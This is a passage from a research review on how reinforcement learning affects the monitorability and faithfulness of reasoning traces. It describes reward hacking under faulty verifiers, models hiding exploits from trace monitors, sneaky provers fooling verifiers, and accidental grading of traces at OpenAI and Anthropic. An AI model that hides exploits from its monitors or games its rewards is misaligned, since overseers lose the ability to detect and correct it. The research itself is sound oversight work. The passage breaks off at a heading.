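$$g=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{hint followed})}{R}\right)\times\sqrt{N_0\,N_1},\qquad R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

Here *p*₁ is how often the model gives the hinted answer when the prompt contains the hint, and *p*₀ is how often it gives that answer without the hint. *R* is therefore the share of hinted answers that are due to the hint. *N*₀ is how often the monitor correctly raises no flag when there is no hint, and *N*₁ is how often it correctly raises no flag when there is a hint but the model ignores it.

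Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 50 per cent of the time with the hint and 10 per cent of the time without it, so that *R* is 0.8. If the monitor flags 60 per cent of the hinted answers, the first factor is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Dividing by *R* corrects for answers that would have matched the hint by chance. If the monitor also leaves unflagged 90 per cent of the cases it shouldn't flag, the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25 when *R* is 1.

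Xiong and colleagues trained two models that already wrote long traces, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used GRPO for 800 steps and varied the training data, with a reward for correct answers and a small one for format. The gains in *g* in the table are averages over both models and several kinds of test question.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
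|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds of data | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except the instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The middle column somewhat overstates the early gains. It compares the starting score with the best score within 300 steps, and the best of several fluctuating scores will usually exceed the first even if nothing has changed. Still, the gains vary considerably between kinds of data, which fluctuation alone would not explain as easily. Training sometimes did harm, as when Qwen3-4B became less monitorable on code questions after training on science.

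Training on instructions, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs, helped most consistently, and it also helped when it came last. After 600 steps on the other data, a further 600 on instructions brought Qwen3-4B to a peak of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for 800 steps without any instructions. The smaller model reached 0.57, compared with 0.42. The models given instructions last trained for longer, but late training otherwise added little, so the extra steps probably don't explain the whole difference. Xiong and colleagues suggest that satisfying explicit constraints teaches the model to connect its reasoning with its output, but they did not test that explanation separately.

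Monitorability correlated positively with accuracy in some subjects and negatively in others, and the subjects in each group differed between the two models. Allowing the smaller model to write longer traces during training slightly improved its performance but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Training it on hard problems resulted in an average monitorability of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones.

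Models also scored lower on faithfulness when the test questions were harder. Xiong and colleagues think a model that can't work out the answer may use the hint without mentioning it. METR's experiment seems to show the opposite, since its models wrote out their work on difficult clues, but in that experiment the difficulty was in using the clues. When the question is hard and the hint is easy, the model has more reason to use the hint and no need to write anything about it.

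### Sharper outputs and attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues compared checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to find out what caused the gains. Checkpoints whose next token was more predictable were usually more monitorable. For the smaller model on medical questions, the correlation between next-token randomness and monitorability was −0.82. Training appears to narrow the model's output to fewer patterns of reasoning, which are easier for a monitor to read.

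The study also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens as it produces a new one. In the more monitorable checkpoints, the trace and the answer both gave more attention to the prompt, but the answer gave less attention to the trace. If the gains came from the model relying more on its written reasoning, one would expect the answer to give more attention to the trace.

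These are correlations, and a network can attend to text without using it. Xiong and colleagues also warn of a "false sense of monitorability". The hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to its prompt may mention the hint more often, regardless of how much the trace affects its answer.

As a check, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and looked at whether the model's answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well on the hint test mostly did well on this test too, while the smaller model's results were less consistent. This is some evidence that monitorability and reliance on the trace can rise together. But a model can pass this test by copying the last line of the trace, even if it ignores the earlier steps.

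### How traces can disclose more and matter no more

The two papers are compatible because one measures monitorability and the other measures causal importance. Suppose a model writes "The professor says B, so I'll go with B." A monitor can tell from this that the hint mattered, so the trace is fully monitorable. But the model would probably have chosen B even without the trace, so the trace's causal importance would be close to zero.

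*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) shows how a model can score higher on disclosing hints but lower on a test of whether its answers depend on its reasoning trace. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4 per cent of traces, against 54.3 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Yet Qwen's answers shifted less than the other model's when Jia and colleagues blocked access to the trace. They conclude that this test of dependence is biased, and a gradient-based measure did rank Qwen higher. Qwen may also have disclosed more while depending on its trace less.

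The models' starting points may also matter. Xiong and colleagues began with models that already wrote long traces, while Yu and colleagues began with models that had learned only to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues found that good traces before RLVR predicted good traces after it, so RLVR may mostly strengthen whatever connection already exists between the trace and the answer.

The breadth of the training data is another possible explanation. A model that sees 20,000 examples of one puzzle has many chances to learn a shortcut for it, while a mixture of subjects offers fewer. The stage of training is a less likely explanation, because at 128 examples per step, 20,000 examples last about 156 steps, well within the period in which Xiong and colleagues saw monitorability rise.

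This explanation was put together after the results were known. To test it directly, researchers could run both the cutting test and the hint test on the same checkpoints, from training runs that start from each kind of model.

### What happens after the early gains

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* had already reported that reasoning traces disclosed hints more often early in training on outcome rewards, and that disclosure then levelled off. Xiong and colleagues cite this paper and the one by Guan and colleagues as evidence that longer training often brings a plateau or a decline. Despite the early gains, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left most of the hints it used unmentioned.

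Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems without hints and tested it during training on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. Among the responses that followed the hint, the share that mentioned it fell as training went on. Mathematics was also the only kind of data on which the models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* lost monitorability after step 300.

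A hint can change a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it, so a drop in how often the model discloses the hint doesn't prove that the hint has stopped affecting the answer through that reasoning. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the undisclosed hint led the model to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which supported the hinted answer.

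Jia and colleagues tested this possibility in a separate arithmetic experiment. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75 per cent of the time. The verifier rewarded only right answers, but a model that always copied the guess would still be rewarded three times out of four. The model increasingly copied wrong guesses, and its accuracy levelled off near 75 per cent. Its traces seldom mentioned the guess.

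They then altered the guess in either the prompt or the trace and measured how much the model's answer shifted. As training continued, the prompt increasingly outweighed the trace, so in this case the hint's influence seemed to bypass the written reasoning.

The verifier in this experiment made no mistakes. It rewarded copying because copying usually produced the right answer, and the reward was the same whether or not the trace mentioned the professor.

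### Faulty verifiers

A verifier can also reward wrong answers, and training then reinforces whatever satisfies the verifier. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models that could solve arithmetic puzzles legitimately but switched to easier exploits during RLVR. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models produced outputs that passed the check without doing the reasoning it was meant to require.

An overseer may not be able to learn of this from the trace. For its 2025 paper, Anthropic also trained models in environments with a deliberate flaw in the reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw, but their traces rarely contained any mention of it.

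Jia and colleagues got a similar result with code. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model faulty programs to repair, along with some of the tests, and rewarded it for passing those tests. The model could earn the reward without repairing anything, by writing a table listing the expected output for each visible test. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its score on hidden tests levelled off at about 32 per cent. Under ordinary training, its reasoning trace almost never revealed that it was using a table.

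That last figure comes from a program that searched the trace for the code of such a table. The program would have missed a trace that described the trick in words, although Jia and colleagues also used a language model as a second judge.

### One task, two rewards

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, isolated the effect of the faulty reward by training two copies of each model on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a reward that favoured something else. In experiments with planted hints, a monitor can succeed by spotting the hint in the trace. A monitor could not do that here because both copies received identical prompts.

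They used three tasks:

- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit. The true reward paid for staying within it, and the faulty one paid for exceeding it.
- **Judging.** The model divided one point between two responses that people had liked equally, one from Gemini and one from Claude. The true reward favoured an even split, and the faulty one favoured 0.9 for Gemini.
- **Coding.** The true reward required the program to pass all ten tests. The faulty reward required it to pass at least one and fail at least one.

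The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, with three runs for each combination. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions, the prompt and the trace, and predicted whether the model was pursuing the stated task. The table gives the range across the three models. The last column uses the same formula for *g* as before, with the faulty reward in place of the hint.

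| Task | Outputs that hacked, true reward | Outputs that hacked, faulty reward | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacked outputs on average, and the mean monitorability score was 0.13. Random flagging would score higher than this on the length task, because the metric heavily penalises failing to flag outputs. The low score came mainly from missed hacks rather than false alarms.

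On the length task, the traces mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, but the outputs could be three times the limit. Some coding runs ended with traces as short as "Output code", while other runs of the same models kept drafting the program in the trace. A monitor could look for bugs in the traces that contained drafts, so its scores varied widely from run to run.

A weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, averaged only 0.04. The stronger monitor did better on the length and coding tasks, where it could use a long list of topics or a draft program as evidence. It gained almost nothing on the judging task, because the traces rarely discussed which company's model had written each response. A single verdict for Gemini also would not stand out. The monitor had no information showing that people had rated the two responses equally, and might have detected the bias only by comparing many verdicts.

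Yan and Hewitt also gave the traces to the original models, which had never trained on the faulty reward, and had them write the outputs. On the length task, these models exceeded the limit in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, although the limit had been set so that they would normally exceed it about a tenth of the time. Something in the traces must therefore have caused the long outputs, probably the long lists of topics to cover. Yet the monitor often failed to recognize what outputs the traces would lead to.

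On coding tasks, the same procedure produced hacked outputs in 26 to 36 per cent of cases, about half the rate of the models that wrote the traces. The traces apparently lacked much of what those models had learned about writing flawed code.

The faulty rewards were more extreme than most real reward errors. An incomplete set of tests normally rewards correct programs along with some incorrect ones, but the faulty coding reward gave no reward for a fully correct program. The length reward directly contradicted the prompt, so a trace that discussed the prompt was bound to be misleading. To test whether this contradiction mattered, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. Average monitorability hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, although it rose for gpt-oss-120b and fell for the other two models.

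This second version shows that a trace may not indicate that the output will be long, even when the prompt sets no word limit. It is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because the model doesn't break any instruction by writing at length. In another experiment, Yan and Hewitt improved monitorability by inferring a description of the reward and adding it to some of the training prompts.

Some models do disclose their exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, found that in many traces the model explicitly justified the exploit. It also found much more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through the same reinforcement learning.

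The difference may be due to the kind of exploit. A model that has to find a weakness in its environment and then take several actions to use it may need to plan in writing, much as METR's models had to write out their work on complicated clues. A model doesn't need to plan to write too many words or favour Gemini, and after enough training it can do either automatically. If this explanation is right, traces would give overseers more warning of elaborate exploits than of simple biases that a faulty reward has trained into the model.

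## Can reasoning be made legible by rewarding it directly?

Developers who want readable reasoning can reward it directly instead of hoping that it stays readable when only the final answer is rewarded. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a strong language model, the prover, to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. They wanted to know whether this would also make the solutions easier for people to check.

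### Helpful and sneaky solutions

If the prover earned its reward simply by getting a high score from the verifier, it could look for wrong solutions that the verifier happens to accept. Kirchner and colleagues made the search for such solutions part of the training, adapting a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It trains on equal numbers of both, written by the original prover and by the provers of earlier rounds.
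2. The prover learns to write solutions in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. The helpful role calls for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role calls for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Each round starts from the original models and changes only the verifier's training data, adding the sneaky solutions that fooled the previous verifier. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

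The prover's reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. If *V*′ is positive, the reward is *V*′ for a solution that suits the role and −*V*′ for one that doesn't. If *V*′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. The table applies this rule to four solutions to the baker's rolls problem, using invented scores.

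| Solution | *V*′ | Reward, helpful role | Reward, sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. 48 − 30 leaves 18. 18 ÷ 6 = 3." | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| "doz-4 mm. mm less tri-x, res hx-iii. The answer is 3." | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. She sells 30, in bags of 6. 30 ÷ 6 = 5." | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. 48 − 30 leaves 18. 18 ÷ 6 = 4." | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

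The garbled solution gets no credit for its right answer. In the helpful role it does even worse than the plausible wrong solution, because the rule puts convincing the verifier ahead of being right. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put being right first, but under that rule the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could separate them without checking any mathematics.

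Under the main rule, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find convincing errors, and the errors became subtler. With a verifier ten times smaller, the prover filled its solutions with empty phrases about defining "useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly tuned settings caused these failures.

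### Tests with people

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw about as many right solutions as wrong ones from each model, so the test measured warranted trust. Someone who accepted every solution would have scored about 50 per cent.

The contractors also judged solutions from a prover trained on an outcome reward alone. This model had started solving each problem in several ways within one response, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors judged its solutions more slowly than the original prover's and made nearly twice as many errors, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

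People judged solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as they had judged the original prover's, although the model now solved many more problems.

This is direct evidence that an outcome reward can make solutions harder for people to check, and that training against a weaker model can prevent it. But it comes from a single set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. The study also left out about a third of the problems in each round because a prover's solutions to them were all right or all wrong.

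In a pilot study, ten contractors became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions as model training went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy a model loses in exchange for legibility the "legibility tax". According to OpenAI, Kirchner's method improved accuracy about half as much as training on correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report final scores of 60 per cent for Kirchner's method and 80 per cent for training on correctness alone.

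Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver with an outcome reward, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions.

The translator is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and convincing a verifier. If the solver's answer is wrong, a more convincing translation earns less reward. A sneaky translator has the true answer but argues for a wrong one. On a test set of grade-school problems, the solver scored 57.0 per cent alone and 56.9 per cent with the translator, while a model trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3 per cent. The base model scored 9.6 per cent.

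The tax almost disappears in these figures, but they may exaggerate its original size. The model in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could also explain its low score. They did not test legibility with people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

Kim and Lee call the translator faithful because its answer matched the solver's 99.8 per cent of the time, but its steps can still differ from those the solver used. The translator resembles the separate explaining component that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, except that a verifier must be able to check what it writes. Such a translation could help someone decide whether an answer is right, but it is poor evidence of how the solver reached it. Kirchner and colleagues accept the same limit for their own method, since they define legibility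 without reference to how the prover reasoned.

### The case against grading traces

The prover-verifier game rewards the verifier's approval only in combination with a known right answer. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the verifier's score alone. In each round, they trained the prover until it found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly and the prover's accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Adding these solutions to the verifier's training data generally made the verifier harder to fool in the next round. But people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions, at least in the flawed pilot study.

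The main objection to rewarding reasoning for looking good is that the model may learn only to make it look good. This danger is greatest when the judge has no answer key. If a judge marks down any trace that mentions a shortcut, the model gets the same reward whether it stops taking the shortcut or only stops mentioning it. Baker and colleagues reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that training a model against a monitor of its traces can lead it to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Kirchner and colleagues preferred a separate translator partly for this reason.

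The drift penalty may have a similar effect without any judge. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. The model trained with the penalty wrote traces that did not match its output, while the one trained without it wrote faithful traces. The penalty may have pulled the trace towards what the original model, which had not learned to exploit the flaws, would have written. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

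### Traces graded by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so while training several released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. A new automated system had detected that some graders, which are language models whose scores contribute to the reward, could see the traces. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

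OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The AI safety organization Redwood Research saw an early draft and assessed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The evidence came from three sources:

- **The graders' scores.** Access to the traces made no measurable difference to them.
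- **Monitorability during training.** The score from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- **Deliberate grading.** OpenAI ran experiments in which graders scored traces on purpose. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties that OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

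Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the disclosure raised. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect. If the model mentions an unwanted goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only then, training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing anything the monitorability score measures. The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3 per cent that the training suppressed something concerning.

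The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so in this example the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have used ten trillion tokens. If so, the penalized attempts would still contain about 150 million tokens. Nobody knows how much training of this kind it takes to change what a model rarely says.

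A model that had learned to make such an omission might still reveal a harmful plan when it needed to work the plan out in writing. Developers would mainly lose information about its tendencies. Redwood also notes that some of OpenAI's assurances rest on unpublished evidence, and that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI. Its graders saw traces in 8 per cent of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In a later review, Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because spillover from rewards on the output, or fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs, may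 affect traces more.

### Rewarding what a trace can do

A developer can instead reward what happens when a model uses the trace. Yu and colleagues added one of their two measures, causal importance or sufficiency, to the outcome reward. For sufficiency, the total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR}$$

Setting α = 1 gave the best results, and an equal weight also worked best for causal importance. At that weight, a right answer after a sufficient trace earns 2, while a right answer after an insufficient trace or a wrong answer after a sufficient one earns 1. Training on either measure generally improved the other.

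For the sufficiency reward, GPT-4o-mini has to derive an answer from the trace rather than grade the trace, so a fluent plan with no numbers fails. A model could still cheat by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still improved. Models trained with either extra reward wrote more of the specific steps that each task required.

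Their other remedy changes the model's starting point rather than the reward. They chose eight puzzles on which both measures had ended near zero and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the weaker model on these traces, without the answers, before starting RLVR. The table gives approximate final scores.

| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
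|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Causal importance was higher after fine-tuning on good explanations, meaning that the model's answers depended more on what it wrote. This is evidence that fine-tuning taught the model more than what good explanations look like. Both measures also kept improving during RLVR, so the outcome reward reinforced useful traces once the model had learned to write them.

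### Writing with a weaker partner

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) train a model with a weaker model as co-author of its reasoning. They cite OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example of what they want to avoid, since it used an algebraic shorthand it had invented to plan its moves in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark's puzzle games.

Training starts with two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a senior that learns and a junior that never changes. They write each solution together, and a coin flip at every word boundary decides which model continues. Both see everything written so far. A verifier checks the final answer, and GRPO updates the senior using only the tokens it wrote.

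Since the junior model writes about half the words, a senior model that drifts into a shorthand the junior can't continue will tend to lose reward. Nobody has to define readable reasoning or label examples of it. Jiao and colleagues switch models between words rather than between sentences because a senior that kept control until the end of each sentence could avoid ending its sentences.

Jiao and colleagues tested the trained senior by having it alternate with the junior after each reasoning step. Together the two models kept 99.8 per cent of the senior's solo score (the chance that at least one of four attempts is right), compared with 94.3 per cent for a senior trained by ordinary GRPO. The junior also predicted the trained senior's text slightly better. The paper's figures imply that it gave each token a geometric mean probability of about 88.9 per cent, against 87.9 per cent after ordinary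 training. On AIME problems this measure showed no difference.

Penalizing the senior for drifting from the junior did not produce the same combination of accuracy and compatibility, so writing together seems to have a benefit that a stronger drift penalty lacks. But the team could succeed without the junior understanding the senior's reasoning. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the senior may correct the junior's mistakes, or that the two may work partly independently. The junior is also a copy of the model that the senior started from, so it may understand habits of that model that would confuse a person.

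### Rewards for information and disclosure

A trace is more useful to a monitor if it carries information about what the model will do. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose a reward based on mutual information, which here measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The reward doesn't require labels or a monitor.

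The estimator belongs to the InfoNCE family, which compares matching pairs with mismatched ones. Here, such an estimator can compare an output's probability after its own trace with its probability after other traces for the same prompt. If the answer 3 has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average over a group of traces, the estimate is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If every trace makes the answer equally probable, the estimate is zero.

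A model that always gives the same answer therefore gets no reward from this term, however good its traces are, so the term could work against an outcome reward that favours consistent right answers. A trace could also score well just by stating the output in advance. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the trace may carry information unrelated to what the monitor checks for.

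Fu and colleagues trained models to disclose what influenced their answers. They built pairs of prompts that differed in one planted influence, such as an additional medical finding, a tentative answer or a fictional incentive to misstate a fact. In one version, language models judged the reasoning trace and the answer separately, and their scores formed the reward. In another, a copy of the model received extra guidance to describe how it used or rejected the planted influence, and the model then learned to write such traces without the guidance.

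A judge in this setting can check the trace against a known influence instead of giving a general impression, which is an advantage over ordinary grading. But a model could still learn to mention anything unusual in its prompt, whether or not it affected the answer. Including cases where the model rejected the influence should somewhat discourage this.

Fu and colleagues also show that the standard monitorability score can be too high. Suppose a hint causes 40 of 50 hinted answers and the monitor flags 30 of the 50. The standard score assumes that every flag falls on an answer the hint caused, which means the monitor has detected 75 per cent of those answers. A stricter score assumes that 10 of the flags fall on the other answers, which means it has detected only 50 per cent. Training generally raised both scores, but on one set of logic questions the standard score rose by 12.45 points while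 the stricter one fell by 6.22.

Planted influences are not available when the problem is an unnoticed flaw in the reward. Yan and Hewitt found that models with a faulty reward kept discussing the task in the prompt while their outputs did something else. Their remedy, reward description training, has three steps:

1. They collect outputs from different points in training that earned a range of rewards, and ask a language model to describe what the reward seems to favour.
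2. They give each candidate description to the original, untrained model and keep the one that raises its reward.
3. They add this description to the prompt during training, so that the model learns to discuss the actual reward in its trace.

After this training, one trace on the coding task included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution." Average monitorability rose by 24 or 42 points, depending on the score used. The method does not grade the trace, so it gives the model no direct incentive to make the trace look innocent. But it leaves the faulty reward in place. A developer with an accurate description of that reward could repair it, which would usually be better than training a model to disclose that it is exploiting the reward.

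### Approval and use

The table compares five of these methods with training on an outcome reward alone. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What earns the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | A right answer that convinces a weaker verifier | About 60% instead of 80% |
| Solver and translator | For the translator, keeping the solver's answer and convincing a verifier | 56.9% instead of 57.0% |
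| Expert traces before RLVR | A right answer | About 50–63% with the larger sets, instead of 30% |
| Joint reward | A right answer, plus causal importance or sufficiency | About the same |
| Tandem RLVR | A right answer written with a weaker model | About the same |

Small models, at least, seem able to reason legibly without losing much accuracy. However, the gain from expert traces may not come from legibility, because the model also learned ways to solve the puzzles from those traces.

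The methods differ more in what they can guarantee about the trace. A judge who reads only the text can't tell whether a model needed its written steps or remembered the answer. Causal importance distinguishes the two cases because it is low when the model remembered the answer. Mutual information should also be low in that case, since the answer hardly changes from one trace to another.

Sufficiency, Tandem RLVR and the prover-verifier game can't separate these two models in this way. They reward text that another model can check or continue, even if the model that wrote it did not need it, so they can make a trace more legible without making it more faithful. All three are less open to the objection about appearances than a simple grade is. An empty but attractive trace will not help another model reach the answer, and the game's verifier trains on solutions that its predecessor wrongly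 accepted.

A model can still learn to exploit a reward for using its reasoning. In the earlier example, the decisive step came in the first tenth of a long trace, and causal importance was only about 0.05. The model could raise that score to about 0.48 by writing padding first, so that the decisive step came in the last tenth. A model that remembered the answer could also earn the reward by learning to answer wrongly whenever the trace was cut short. Yu and colleagues saw more useful steps and did not see these tricks, but their models were small. Redwood's concern about weak pressures in very large training runs also applies to these rewards.

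## Do people judge answers better when they can read the reasoning?

Before models wrote long reasoning traces, researchers studied how explanations affect people's use of AI advice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite a 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was correct. Explanations like these increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

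*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites Fok and Weld (2024) for the view that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the view that people verify only when it takes little effort. A short trace about the baker's rolls is easy to check, because the reader only has to confirm a multiplication, a subtraction and a division. When a trace runs to several thousand words on a chemistry problem, a layperson can judge little except how competent it sounds.

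### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a base payment of 3 dollars. There were 25 people in each of five conditions, and all of them saw the problem and R1's answer. What else they saw depended on the condition:

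- **Answer alone:** nothing else.
- **Trace:** R1's full reasoning trace.
- **Summary:** a summary of the trace by another model, in fewer than 250 words.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was correct, which a different model wrote without seeing the trace.
- **Two-sided explanation:** arguments from that same model for and against the answer.

The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This measure can fall because people accept fewer wrong answers or because they accept more right ones, so it helps to separate the two. If people accept a share *P* of all answers, a share *F* of those are wrong, and half of all answers are wrong, then

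$$\text{wrong answers accepted}=\frac{P\,F}{0.5}\qquad\qquad\text{right answers accepted}=\frac{P\,(1-F)}{0.5}$$

When people saw the traces, they accepted 64.5 per cent of the answers, and 41.9 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong. Since half of all the answers were wrong, people accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers (0.645 × 0.419 / 0.5) and 75 per cent of the right ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
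|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. (Another set of figures in the paper, which fits a slightly smaller sample, implies a rise from 61 to 76 per cent for right answers and from 53 to 55 per cent for wrong ones.)

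Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept more answers regardless of correctness. This partly fits the one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. It does not fit the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers but not wrong ones. However, the traces failed to help people reject wrong answers, since readers still accepted more than half of them.

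The paper also says that only the two-sided explanation reduced false trust below the level for answers alone, but in its figures, false trust was higher for answers alone than in any of the other four conditions. The paper suggests that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but it implies that the traces and explanations gave readers useful information.

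### Significance tests

The paper's regression tests compare each condition with the two-sided explanation, so none compares traces with answers alone. Two of the twelve tests of people's decisions are significant at the usual 0.05 level. People judged more answers correctly with two-sided explanations than with answers alone (*p* = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (*p* = 0.017). Simpler comparisons in the same appendix give intervals that include zero in both cases, so neither result is firm.

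In the regression, accuracy was also almost identical for traces and two-sided explanations, with an odds ratio of 1.01. The evidence that traces improve on a bare answer is therefore nearly as strong as the evidence that two-sided explanations do.

The published percentages also allow a rough version of the missing comparison. People accepted 75 of 100 right answers when they saw traces and 58 of 96 when they saw only the answers, a difference of 15 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 2 to 28). For wrong answers, the difference was close to zero (about −14 to +14). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each person's eight judgements as independent. The experiment gives no sign that traces led people to accept more wrong answers, but it was too small to rule this out.

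### Readers who could not solve the problem

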